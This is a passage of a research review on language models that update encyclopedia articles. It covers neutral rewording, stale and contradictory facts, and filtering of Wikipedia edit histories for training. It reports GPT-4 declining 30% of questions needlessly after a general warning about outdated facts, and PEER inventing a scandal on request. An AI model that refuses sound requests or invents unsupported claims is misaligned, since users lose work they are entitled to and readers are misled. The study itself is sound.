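Repairing biased text went better. Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased sentences under four sets of instructions and compared its edits with those Wikipedia editors had made to the same sentences. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words the editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. It typically added more than it deleted, while the editors did the opposite. In one case, an editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", and GPT-4 rewrote much of the sentence. With the simpler of two prompting methods, an instruction to make only necessary changes raised the share of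 GPT-4's removals that matched the editors' from 37% to 47%, but lowered the share of the editors' removals that GPT-4 also made from 77% to 67%.

In a further test, 147 American crowdworkers compared the rewrites and chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time. They were not Wikipedia editors, and GPT-4's smoother grammar may have influenced them. But the editors' versions were not always better. One sentence said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" various conditions, and a Wikipedia editor strengthened the claim by changing this to "treats". GPT-4 offered "claims to treat" and "provides services". "Claims to treat" is closer to what a reader needs to know, although Wikipedia advises care with "claim" because it can suggest that the speaker is not credible.

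*Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) tested a newer model on harder cases, 107 sentences that editors had disputed on Wikipedia's neutrality noticeboard. The researchers divided the neutrality policy into about 120 rules, each with a condition and an action, and then had DeepSeek-V4, an open Chinese model, rewrite the sentences.

| Rules supplied | Disputes resolved by DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|
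| None | 32.7% |
| All | 63.5% |
| Only those whose condition the sentence met | 68.2% |

A model selects the rules in an extra step, checking the sentence against each condition in turn, because an ordinary search for similar passages often finds the wrong rule. For a sentence calling Hamas a "militant organization", the search returned guidance on describing political movements instead of the applicable rule on attributing disputed descriptions.

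Using rules produces a large gain, but selecting them adds only five sentences out of 107 to that gain. Another model judged the results, although two people who checked 40 cases ranked the methods in the same order. Rewrites made with selected rules also preserved somewhat fewer of the original facts, scoring 4.13 out of 5 compared with 4.70 without any rules.

Written rules helped considerably here, unlike in the detection test. The two results are compatible because Sun and colleagues started with sentences that a human editor had already found faulty. An editor model working alone isn't told which sentences are faulty. It also has to judge due weight, which neither experiment tested because both used single sentences. Johnson and colleagues consider due weight as important as tone and often much harder to assess.

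### When opinion belongs in the article

Having models delete all opinion would be a simple precaution if they have trouble telling slanted wording from neutral wording, but it would also remove much commentary that belongs in an article. An article about a film should report what critics thought of it, and one about a disputed medical treatment should report what experts say. Johnson and colleagues stress that an impartial summary of reliable sources can be quite positive or quite negative. For contentious subjects, the article should describe the controversy, including the criticism, without trying to settle it or find a middle position.

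Wikipedia's policy addresses the risk of bias through attribution and due weight. An article may not state that Shakespeare is the greatest author in English, but it may say that scholars and the public widely consider him one of the greatest. Editors can replace a claim that someone is the best baseball player with a report of which experts have praised him, or with a fact such as his batting average. "Many people think" is not good enough, because readers can't tell who those people are or how many there are.

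Attribution alone doesn't justify including a view, however. Naming one supporter and one opponent can make a fringe belief look as respectable as the scientific consensus. An editor also shouldn't attribute every statement just to be safe. "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" is an error because it presents a fact as an opinion.

A system told to delete all opinion would introduce a slant of its own. Suppose a news story says that a clinic treats arthritis with herbs, and quotes a doctor who considers the treatment worthless. The system would keep the clinic's claim because it reads like a fact, and delete the doctor's comment because it reads like an opinion. It would favour whichever side makes its case in plain declarative sentences, which is how press releases are usually written.

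A better instruction would distinguish a source's own loaded wording from the opinions it reports. An editor model can usually drop a reporter's "long-overdue" without losing information, but if it keeps Mark Hale's criticism, it has to attribute it to him. Whether the article should include the criticism at all depends on how other reliable sources treat it, which a model can't determine from one newspaper story. For a routine update, such as a change of director, leaving Hale out is a reasonable default that a human editor can reverse. But leaving out reported opinions would remove much of what readers want from an article about a film or a political dispute.

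Johnson and colleagues add that a single edit need not be neutral, because editors with different views correct one another and the article improves over time. The argument is weaker for a model that makes thousands of edits, because its errors are likely to lean the same way each time, as GPT-3.5's did. Those errors would accumulate, while the errors of a mixed group of people might partly cancel out.

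## Why do updated articles still contain stale or contradictory facts?

An edit that is neutral and fully supported by its source can still leave the article wrong if an outdated sentence remains. In the invented museum article, the edit reported that Anna Reyes had left, but the sentence naming her as director stayed. This happens easily when a model adds new information without revising the older sentences it affects.

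### Revision and update

Martin and Van Durme apply the distinction between revision and update to encyclopedia articles, but the distinction is older than language models. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991) argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* that the accepted rules for revision assume an unchanged world, so they give wrong answers when the world changes. Aravanis (2021) restates their example in *Relevance in Belief Update*.

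Someone looks into a dim room and sees either a book or a magazine on the table, but can't tell which. They tell a robot to put the book on the floor if it is on the table. If b means "the book is on the table" and m means "the magazine is on the table", the person starts out believing

(b and not m) or (not b and m).

After the robot finishes, the person learns "not b". Revision would eliminate the first possibility and leave "not b and m", which means the magazine must be on the table. That conclusion is unjustified, because moving a book cannot put a magazine there. Updating instead means working out what the robot would have done in each case. If the book was on the table, the table is now empty, and if the magazine was there, it still is. The person can therefore conclude only "not b".

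The rules for revision add new information to the old beliefs if it does not contradict them. An editor model that only adds sentences does the same, which works for a new fact like the height of a castle tower. But if a politician changes jobs, the model has to work out which old sentences are no longer true, even though the source may mention none of them. It also has to leave the other sentences alone. Aravanis proved that Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for update do not guarantee this, since some procedures that follow them still give the result that the magazine is on the table. He proposed an extra rule that new information may change only the beliefs it is relevant to.

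### The Holli Sullivan example

Logan and colleagues give an example of a missed update. The old Wikipedia article on Holli Sullivan began by stating that she serves in the Indiana House of Representatives. The evidence included a table showing that she took office as Indiana's secretary of state on March 16, 2021. It also included a sentence stating that Governor Eric Holcomb had appointed her to finish the term of Connie Lawson, who had announced in February 2021 that she planned to resign. The researchers' editor model, EDIT5, handled this differently from Wikipedia's editors.

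| Part of the article | Wikipedia's editors | EDIT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | Secretary of state since March 2021 | Serves in the House |
| Her time in the House | From 2014 to 2021 | Still in the present tense |
| Date of the appointment | 2021 | January 2020 |

EDIT5 added a single sentence at the end of the article. Its date for Holcomb replacing Lawson is impossible, because it is 13 months before the date the same sentence gives for Lawson announcing her plan to resign. The sentence also still calls Sullivan "Representative".

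The error in the opening sentence is harder to catch than the one in the date. A reader can see that "serves in the House" contradicts "became secretary of state" only by knowing that one person can't hold both offices, so a model that checks for direct contradictions could miss the conflict. In a sample of 100 outputs from EDIT5, a 2021 model, 21 had a wrong number or date. Current models write much better, but they still produce stale facts for several reasons.

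### The old version comes from memory

A model may have learned of a change and still write the old version. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models on this reform in *ViAdminShift*. At least 20 had learned of it, in the sense that they named the correct new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform.

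When the question used an old address and did not mention the reform, 14 of those 20 models named the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Some Claude models often named both provinces, but models from other companies almost never did. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised six models to 100%, though Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 20%.

The position of the date also affected the answers. Many systems put today's date in the standing instructions a model receives before any question. With reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models given the date this way still named only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. Putting "as of" in the question instead lowered that share by 74 percentage points for GPT-6. With both the "as of" wording and reasoning turned on, seven of eight models never named only the old province. Phan and Nguyen designed these date tests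 after seeing their main results, and the tests cover a single reform, but putting the date in the request itself takes little effort.

Some of the old answers may be reasonable, because a question that names an abolished district could be about the boundaries before the reform. When Phan and Nguyen used a ward's new name instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly put the new province first. But when the new name had also existed before the reform, a DeepSeek model still gave the old province 82% of the time.

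These questions came without a source. An editor model has one, but the source may omit a needed fact. For example, a news story about a factory fire may not give the factory's current province, and the model may then supply the old province from memory.

### Outdated pages override what the model knows

An editor model always has at least one outdated document in front of it, the article it is updating, and a web search may find others. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how such text affects answers. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019, each with a supporting passage, and selected the questions whose answers can change over time. For each model they calculated

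gap = (share of answers that match current facts) − (share that match the 2019 answers).

A positive gap means that the model's answers agree with the present more than with 2019.

| Model | Gap without the passage | Gap with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 points | −14.9 points |
| Ministral 8B | +4.9 points | −15.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.7 points | −13.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12.4 points | −21.3 points |

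The first three models tended to give current facts until they read the old passage. The figures are approximate because the current answers came from an automated web search that was right about 90% of the time.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested models on 317 facts from medicine, law, software and platform policy that official sources had since reversed. Outdated documents flipped 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Also instructing the models to follow the document raised the rates to 66% and 75%. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so the errors arose because they relied on old and new documents alike.

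Retrieving the current page along with the outdated one does not fully solve the problem. In *HoH* (2025), adding outdated passages to relevant ones substantially reduced accuracy, and retrieving only outdated passages did more harm than retrieving nothing relevant. Phan and Nguyen also gave models old and new passages together. Seven small models with no stored information about the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, compared with 0–5% for five models that had it. The five also differed from the seven in size or developer, so stored information may not explain the whole difference.

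Labelling each passage with its date improved the small models' results by at most four points, and dates alone helped only modestly in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. A date shows when a passage was written, but not whether it is still true. A 2019 page is probably still right about who built a castle, but may be wrong about who owns it. Stating when the old information stopped applying worked far better, and the larger models then switched to the current answer almost every time. For the Sullivan article, the instruction could state that she left the House in 2021.

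### Early news reports change

A source can also go out of date after an editor model has used it. News organisations often publish a story within minutes of an event and rewrite it as they learn more. The first version of one report said that the White House was on lockdown after a vehicle hit a security barrier, and a later version said the lockdown had lasted about an hour. If a model used only the first version, the encyclopedia article could continue to describe the lockdown as ongoing.

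In *NewsEdits 2.0*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied whether the first version of an article gives any warning of later changes. Professional journalists labelled the reasons for changes in about 9,200 pairs of old and new sentences. The researchers then compared 100 sentences from older versions, some of which were later factually updated.

| What the sentence contained | Later had a factual update | Did not |
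|---|---|---|
| Recent event | 50% | 8% |
| Developing event | 30% | 0% |
| Statistic | 28% | 8% |
| Description | 10% | 50% |
| Opinion or analysis | 2% | 39% |

Sentences at risk of going out of date typically said that a trial had not yet started or that there were no immediate reports of casualties. An encyclopedia editor could reasonably wait before adding such statements.

Predicting individual changes was much harder. Spangher and colleagues scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of changed sentences that a predictor finds with the share of its predicted changes that are correct. GPT-4 scored 15.4 out of 100, a smaller model fine-tuned on the task scored 25.4, and a former journalist who saw only the sentences scored 41.2. Newer models may do better, but even the journalist's score was low, partly because whether a newsroom updates a particular sentence depends on chance.

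Weak predictions were still useful. Spangher and colleagues gave GPT-4 an old sentence and questions about it, and measured how often it declined to answer.

| Extra information given to GPT-4 | Declined when the fact had not changed | Declined when it had probably changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| A general warning about outdated facts | 30.0% | 98.8% |
| The predicted chance of a change | 10.6% | 95.9% |

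GPT-4 never declined to answer without a warning. A general warning caused needless refusals, most of which the predictions prevented. GPT-4 also wrote the questions and judged the answers, although its judgments agreed well with the researchers' on 100 questions they checked by hand. An editor model could use similar predictions to delay adding some claims, or to write "as of 10 May" beside them.

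### One event changes many facts

A single event can make sentences false in many places, and a model may know about the event without working out its consequences. Phan and Nguyen tested models on a reform that merged provinces and renamed wards. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all named the correct current province for each of the 29 former provinces that had merged into one with a different name. They did worse on renamed wards. Even when the question mentioned the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the new name for 65% of them, Claude Fable 5.1 for 46% and GPT-6 for 40%.

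Alerting a model to a change can make it alter facts that are still correct. When the question mentioned the reform or gave a recent date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some wards in a neighbouring province even though their province had not changed. This lowered the models' accuracy on such wards by 18–21 points. Tests for stale facts should therefore also include facts that have not changed.

### Rewriting the contradicted sentence

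*Automated system can rewrite outdated sentences in Wikipedia articles* (MIT News, 2020) describes an early remedy that works on one sentence at a time. The system takes an outdated sentence and a new claim that contradicts it. In one example, a fund considered 28 of its 42 minority holdings significant according to the outdated sentence, and 23 of 43 according to the new claim.

1. A classifier labels the two sentences as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral, which means that neither supports nor contradicts the other.
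2. If they disagree, a second component removes as few words as possible from the old sentence to make the pair neutral. Here it removes "28" and "42".
3. A generator fills the gaps with words from the claim, in this case "23" and "43", and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.

Crowdworkers rated the results an average of 4 out of 5 for factual updating and 3.85 for grammar. Limiting the changes in this way is still a good idea because models often damage text they should only copy, and it protects the rest of the sentence. But a person had to supply the claim, and the system only corrected sentences that disagreed with it. It might have labelled Sullivan's two offices as neutral rather than contradictory, and left the text saying she was in the House.

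### Changing related facts when news arrives

ERASE, a system that Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, describe, looks for every stored fact that a new document affects. It keeps a collection of short facts, each with a record of when it was true. When a document arrives, ERASE

1. retrieves the stored facts most similar to the document
2. asks a model whether the document supports each fact, leaves it unchanged or makes it false, and then whether the model can rewrite the false ones as true statements
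3. extracts new facts from the document and adds them.

For instance, when ERASE processes an article about the death of Queen Elizabeth II, it should update the stored fact that she is Scotland's head of state to name King Charles III instead. A system that only stores the new article would keep both the old and new facts and might later retrieve the old one.

Li and colleagues tested ERASE on questions about news and invented conversations in which facts changed over time. ERASE raised accuracy over simply storing each document by 7–13 percentage points with Mixtral 8x7B and 6–10 points with Llama 3 8B. Both are fairly small models from 2023–24.

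ERASE did not help when a change had to be inferred. In one conversation, Bob says he has changed jobs but doesn't mention that Jane is no longer his colleague. Mixtral got 20.1% of questions like this right with ERASE and 20.9% without it after one change. Among the errors that Li and colleagues examined in the news test, the most common cause was failing to retrieve every fact that needed rewriting. A fact about Jane may have little in common with a sentence about Bob's new employer, so a search for similar text can miss it.

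ERASE also lowered accuracy on conversation facts that had not changed, from 86.0% to 82.0% with Mixtral in one test, mainly because it paraphrased some details badly when it split the text into short facts. Li and colleagues warn that such errors could accumulate over many thousands of edits. Mixtral did much better on the inferred changes when it could read the whole conversation, getting 43.2% right. An editor model should probably see the whole article when it looks for stale sentences, even if it then rewrites only one paragraph. Finding other articles affected by the same event still requires a search.

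### Searching Wikipedia for contradictions

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for claims that contradict each other. It shows the conflicting passages to a person and does not edit the articles itself.

A typical contradiction concerns the French title Duke of Châtellerault. One Wikipedia table dated the title to 1492, the year its first holder was born, but the text of the articles gave 1515. An ordinary fact-checker might find the table, mark 1492 as supported and stop. CLAIRE keeps searching for evidence against the claim for up to ten steps, using each result to plan the next search. It also looks up people with similar names and explains specialist terms, then scores from 0 to 1 how likely the claim is to conflict with other information.

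Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts chosen at random from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as real contradictions. That gives

23 / 700 = 3.3%,

with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6–5.0%. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the 656 facts that CLAIRE passed. But the 21 false alarms mean that an editor who accepted every warning would be wrong almost half the time.

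Semnani and colleagues then tested CLAIRE on 478 facts, 196 of which had a known contradiction. Its AUROC was 75.1%, which means that it scores a randomly chosen fact with a contradiction higher than a randomly chosen fact without one about three times in four. Guessing would give 50%, and a simpler method that searched once and judged the results reached 73.0%. The researchers had used CLAIRE to help find the contradictions in this collection, so the test probably includes too few of the kind CLAIRE misses.

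Many false alarms came from confusing people or things with the same name. Others came from rounded numbers, translated titles, or statements about different periods. Statements about different periods matter most for updates, because an article can correctly say both that Sullivan served in the House in 2015 and that he became secretary of state in 2021.

In a user study, eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another without it, when they could use search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain on an ordinary article could be lower.

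Most of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected were not stale facts. Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7%, including 23.0% in which the figures differed by only one, while conflicts over dates, durations or the order of events made up 7.9%. CLAIRE can't find a stale fact if every article repeats it, because nothing in Wikipedia contradicts it. It should be more useful just after an update, when one article has the new fact and others still have the old one, but the researchers did not test it that way.

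## How are past edits filtered for training, and does it reduce invention?

CLAIRE finds errors that are already in an article. Developers can also try to prevent errors by fine-tuning a model, which means continuing its training on good examples of a single task, in this case editing. Wikipedia's history contains millions of updates written by people. Each edit record used for training consists of the old paragraph, the revised paragraph and the source behind the change. But people often include information that isn't in their source, and a model trained on their edits learns to do the same.

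### How a human edit teaches a model to invent

One edit in FRUIT, the collection of past Wikipedia edits, states that the cinematographer Isidore Mankofsky died at his home in Los Angeles. The evidence that Logan and colleagues print beside it gives his age, the date of his death and some of his films, but not where he died. The Wikipedia editor had presumably read an obituary, so the edit itself may be good, but training on it would still reward a model for naming a place that its source doesn't mention.

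Fine-tuning makes the human's revised text more probable, given the old paragraph and the source. Suppose that 100 edit records report appointments, that none of the sources gives the day, and that 30 of the revisions give it anyway. If q is the probability that the model adds a day, its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

L(q) = −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q).

| Probability of adding a day | Average loss |
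|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

The loss is lowest when the model adds a weekday in 30% of edits, the rate in the human edits, and infinite if it never adds one. But the model can't determine which day is right. If it picks one at random, it will add about 30 weekdays in 100 new edits, and about 4 will be right and 26 wrong.

A model that always chose the likeliest wording would leave the day out in this example. But 30% is an average, and the rate may be much higher for some kinds of news. If 80% of the revisions about court rulings gave a day, the same model would give a day for every ruling.

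News headlines used as training data can also contain facts missing from their source text. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) found such facts in 35% of the 300 headlines they examined from Gigaword, a collection that pairs headlines with text from the articles. In one case, the text reported that Microsoft was unveiling a new operating system, and the headline added that businesses would get it on Thursday. A model trained to predict "Thursday" from that text may learn to invent dates for other articles.

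Filtering means removing or repairing faulty records before training. If 30 of 100 records about appointments were faulty, and a filter removed 24 of them along with 7 sound ones, 69 records would remain, 6 of them faulty. The faulty share, which training rewards the model for matching, would fall from 30% to about 9%.

### FRUIT's three steps

Logan and colleagues built FRUIT by comparing two snapshots of English Wikipedia taken a year apart, in three steps.

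1. Compare the introduction of each article in the two snapshots to find what changed. Then search the later sections of other articles for new sentences, table rows and list entries that mention the same subject.
2. Discard articles with only stylistic changes, by keeping those whose new version names at least one new entity, such as a person, place or film.
3. Match each changed sentence to evidence. If the sentence names a new entity that a piece of evidence also mentions, count that evidence as support.

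By this rule, the evidence supported 135,000 of the 407,000 edits in the training data, or about a third. The rest were either superficial changes or new claims without support. They stayed in the training data because the third step only labels edits, without removing any. Logan and colleagues warned that the unsupported claims could teach a model to hallucinate.

The shared-entity rule is easy to apply to hundreds of thousands of edits, but it is a weak test of support. EDIT5's faulty sentence about Holli Sullivan would probably pass, because it mentions Connie Lawson, who also appears in the evidence, and the rule doesn't check the sentence's impossible date. The rule can also miss real support, for example when an edit changes a score or a date without naming anyone new.

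For testing, nine annotators corrected 914 articles by hand. They highlighted claims that the evidence did not support, then deleted them and changed only what was needed to keep the text fluent. Another annotator checked the work. The whole job took about 500 hours, or 33 minutes per article. The annotators kept 84.5% of the evidence labels and most of the wording, so many of the edits without a label were probably harmless rewording.

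Deleting words can also create an error. In the completed example that Logan and colleagues print, Wikipedia's editors had written that the footballer Joshua King "returned to the top flight with a move to Everton". The annotator removed the unsupported words and left "he returned to Everton", which implies that he had played for Everton before, though nothing in the article or the evidence suggests this.

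### Scoring an update

EDIT5 is a version of T5, a Google language model, fine-tuned on FRUIT. Unlike ordinary T5, it writes only a numbered marker for each sentence that should stay the same, and a program then copies that sentence from the old article. It also writes the number of the evidence it will use before each new or changed sentence, which makes it choose the evidence first. The program removes these reference markers at the end.

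Logan and colleagues also needed a new way to score the results. ROUGE, a standard measure, compares the words in a model's text with those in a human's version. In an update, most of those words come from the old article. Suppose the old article has 80 words and a human editor adds 40. A system that returns the old article has a precision of 1, because all its words are in the human version, and a recall of 80/120. Its score is

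2 × 1 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8,

or 80 out of 100, for doing nothing. On FRUIT, the unchanged article scored 78.1 and EDIT5 scored 78.6.

UpdateROUGE solves this by comparing only the updated sentences. A second measure, unsupported entity tokens, counts the word fragments in names that appear in neither the old article nor the evidence. The table gives both measures for models of the same size.

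| System | UpdateROUGE | Unsupported entity tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old article, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| T5 without the evidence | 31.1 | 2.67 |
| T5 with the evidence | 44.3 | 2.34 |
| EDIT5 without reference markers | 45.1 | 1.89 |
| EDIT5 without copy markers | 45.5 | 1.66 |
| EDIT5 | 46.3 | 1.54 |

Both kinds of marker helped, and the reference markers reduced unsupported names more. These rows come from an experiment in the paper's appendix that varied only the output format. Logan and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered edits for comparison, so their results don't show how much the filtering contributed. The second measure misses some errors, since an edit can contain the right names and still misstate how they are related.

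In another test, the researchers told EDIT5 which sentences the human editors had added or changed and which evidence to use. EDIT5 included more of the names in the human version (64.5%, up from 53.1%), but its unsupported entity tokens rose from 1.54 to 2.42. This may be because a model told to write a sentence will write one even when the evidence contains too little information for it.

Logan and colleagues also read 100 updates by the largest version of EDIT5. In 50, the evidence supported every new claim, although 22 of these left out something the human editors had included. Another 35 contained at least one unsupported claim, and 14 made no change. (The published counts add up to 99.) So about 41% of the articles EDIT5 changed contained an unsupported claim.

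Wrong numbers and dates were the most common fault, appearing in 21 outputs. Fourteen outputs contained claims unrelated to the evidence, and 11 distorted the evidence. We might expect many date errors from a model trained on revisions with unexplained dates, but these counts don't prove that the training data caused them. In the Sullivan example, the correct date was in the evidence.

### The filters in PEER and WiNELL

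*PEER* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger share of Wikipedia's edit history. Its model edits a text according to a short plan, such as "add more information", and about 7 million edits were left to train it on after filtering. *WiNELL* (Gangi Reddy and colleagues) was far more selective, keeping fewer than 2,000 of the more than 20,000 edits it collected from articles on over 2,000 subjects.

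| Filter | Used for | What it removes | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted edits | PEER | Vandalism and edits that others rejected | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Bot edits | PEER | Automatic changes | Unsupported claims by people |
| Edits citing pages that can't be found | PEER | Many edits with dead links | Claims missing from a page that still exists |
| Very long edits | Both | Large rewrites | A single invented date |
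| Edits that add no link | WiNELL | Changes without a new source | Claims that the new link does not support |
| Repeated or conflicting changes | WiNELL | Back-and-forth editing | Errors that nobody disputed |
| Reference lists and external links | WiNELL | Changes outside the article's text | Any error in the text itself |

WiNELL's filtering removed unreadable text, formatting errors and very short edits. PEER's filters limited how often the same editor's comment could appear, so that routine changes would not dominate.

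None of these filters compares a claim with its source. A new link suggests that an editor added information, but the linked page may not support it. In the gene-article comparison, this was true of about a quarter of Wikipedia's statements. Even a strict filter that discards nine records in ten can therefore keep many that train a model to invent claims.

As another partial safeguard, PEER includes up to three documents in each record, taken from pages cited in the old or new paragraph. If there are too few, a search engine looks for pages that match the revised text. Searching with the revised text is more likely to find support, but an editor model in real use has no finished revision to search with. Schick and colleagues call this a major limitation. They also found that the trained model often made claims that were false or that its documents did not support.

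In one session, a researcher told PEER to "Add info on the scandal", although its documents mentioned no scandal. PEER invented one about internet censorship. When allowed to choose its next edit, it wrote the plan "remove unsourced claim" and deleted the sentence. Wikipedia's edit history contains many examples of people removing bad claims, so a model trained on it can learn to remove claims as well as invent them. But the researchers chose the best of three outputs at each step, so PEER may not correct itself reliably.

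Many of the cited pages in WiNELL's data were missing or unreadable, so its developers had GPT-4o write replacements that contained the facts in the corresponding edits.

Even careful filtering can leave poor examples that look acceptable. In *Edisum*, Šakota, Johnson and colleagues (2024) studied edit summaries, the short comments in which Wikipedia editors explain their changes. Two coders read 100 summaries. They agreed that 23% were misleading, and at least one coder judged 46% misleading. For experienced editors, the figures were lower, at 12% and 32%, but selecting editors by experience would not have solved the problem.

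Šakota and colleagues filtered out bot edits, reverted edits and edits by people who had made fewer than 30, among others. They then trained one small model on the remaining human-written edit summaries and another on summaries written by GPT-3.5. When raters compared both models with human editors and GPT-4, they most often chose the summaries from the model trained on human data as the worst. The model trained on GPT-3.5's summaries did about as well as the human editors. Describing an edit is easier than updating an article, but the result suggests that replacing flawed targets can work better than filtering them out.

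### Tests with and without filtering

Gangi Reddy and colleagues report no comparison between filtered and unfiltered edits either. The most useful controlled tests come from summarisation, where the human-written summaries used for training also contain facts missing from the source.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) used XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Only about 50,000 of its 200,000 training summaries were clean, meaning that every name in them also appeared in the article. The researchers trained BART, a language model from Facebook, on different mixtures of clean and noisy examples. When the mixture was noisier, fewer of the names in BART's summaries were factual. Every mixture had 50,000 examples, so the amount of training can't explain the difference.

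The same paper's figures also show what happens when filtering reduces the amount of data.

| BART's training data | Names judged factual | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| All of XSum's training set | 82.8% | 45.1 |
| 50,000 clean examples | 91.8% | 40.6 |

Filtering cut the share of names judged non-factual from 17.2% to 8.2%, but ROUGE scores also fell. Among training mixtures of equal size, the noisier ones also led to higher ROUGE scores. The human summaries used for scoring contain outside facts as well, so a model can score higher by imitating them. A developer who chose a model by ROUGE would therefore reject the filter.

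"Factual" is a more lenient standard than an encyclopedia needs. An article about an abandoned chameleon said it was found in Marl Park, and a generated summary said it was found in Cardiff. The researchers counted this as a factual hallucination because it was true but not in the article. On Wikipedia, it would be an unsupported claim. The percentages also come from an automatic classifier that was right about 91% of the time.

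*Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) also reports that simply filtering the training data reduces invented names. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) reports that more of the names in the summaries came from the source with filtered datasets than with the originals. The gain was largest for datasets that had contained the most invented names.

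In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021), a model was trained only on summaries whose names all appeared in the article. On test cases that met the same condition, its score for matching the names in human summaries rose from 63.0 to 66.0, with little loss of ROUGE. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022), Guo, Clavel and colleagues instead filtered the data by using several models to check whether each summary agreed with its source. They report improvements in nearly all aspects of quality.

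Most of these experiments use names both to filter the training data and to judge the result. They are good evidence that filtering unsupported names out of the training data reduces unsupported names in the output. They are much weaker evidence that it reduces errors such as a wrong reason for someone's departure, which a model can invent without adding a name.

### Dropping the examples a model finds hardest

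Kang and Hashimoto proposed loss truncation, a three-step method that filters training examples by the model's loss on them, without checking the source. In Gigaword, headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for headlines that the text supported. More than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 contained facts missing from the text.

1. Train the model on everything, so that its losses become informative.
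2. Keep a running estimate of the loss above which a chosen share of the examples falls.
3. Continue training, but ignore the examples above that threshold.

With the share set at 60%, crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Headlines from the new method scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the best standard method and 3.63 for human headlines. But the new method also generated several headlines at a time and chose from the most likely tenth, so the improvement isn't due to loss truncation alone. The human headlines were also easy to beat, since about a third of them contained facts that were not in the article.

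*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* later tested loss truncation on XSum. With 70% of the data dropped, the share of names missing from the source fell only from 42.0% to 40.6%, and ROUGE fell from 45.1 to 42.7. A sentence can have a high loss just because it is unusual, and a common invention such as "Thursday" may have a low loss because it is easy to predict.

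Kang and Hashimoto also tried the method on restaurant descriptions written from structured data. The score for word overlap with the human descriptions rose from 0.64 to 0.72, but this doesn't show whether the model invented less.

### Learning from bad examples instead of discarding them

Recent studies mostly combine filtering with other techniques, so the effect of filtering is harder to isolate. *MIH-TCCT* (2025) tested each part of a method that trains a Llama 3.1 model on both text and code. Leaving out the filter lowered the model's consistency scores by an average of only 0.97%, about half the loss from leaving out the main training step.

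Fine-tuning can still make a fairly modern model less faithful. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on medical summaries. After ordinary fine-tuning, unsupported medical conditions rose from 8 to 15 and unsupported procedures from 2 to 11. The summaries were fluent, scoring 4.53, but their consistency score fell sharply to 3.03.

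The same study reduced errors with a detector that flags unsupported content for the model to correct. Its full method also uses preference training, where a faulty example can serve as the worse of two answers. For an editor model, the better version of a paragraph might give only the month stated in the source, while the worse version adds an invented day.

Researchers obtain the worse answers in different ways. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) has GPT-4o mark the unfaithful words in generated summaries. Summaries with no marked words become positive examples, and the rest become negative ones. Marking individual words is useful because most words in a bad summary may be faithful. *TrueBrief* (2026) creates errors deliberately, by replacing names with related but false ones or by adding unsupported details in a paraphrase.

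These methods should suit encyclopedia updates, because they can teach a model what to leave out as well as what to write. But the result depends on which answers are preferred in training. More general preference training made Tulu-3 70B's summaries less faithful.

### What filtering loses

Losing examples is a serious problem in languages that have little data. *mFACE* (2022) filtered news summaries in 45 languages, using a model that judged whether each article supported its summary. In all but three languages, fewer than half of the summaries passed. The share that passed ranged from 69% in Japanese to 28% in Punjabi. Scottish Gaelic went from 1,313 examples to 557. Some of the rejected summaries may have been sound, since the judging model could be less accurate in some languages than in others.

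Filtering also favours short edits, even without a length limit. Suppose each claim in an edit has a 90% chance of support, independently of the others. A filter that accepts only fully supported edits would keep 90% of those with one claim, but only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of those with ten. A model trained on the rest would see many small insertions and few thorough rewrites. Loss truncation has a similar bias, because it favours headlines that are easy to predict.

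The choice of filter matters even more for stale facts. A filter that requires a new name or link will tend to remove the edits from which a model learns to correct old text. Changing "serves in the House" to "served in the House" may add neither, and deleting an outdated sentence adds neither. FRUIT partly avoids this because it selects whole articles, so a change of tense can be kept if another sentence names someone new.

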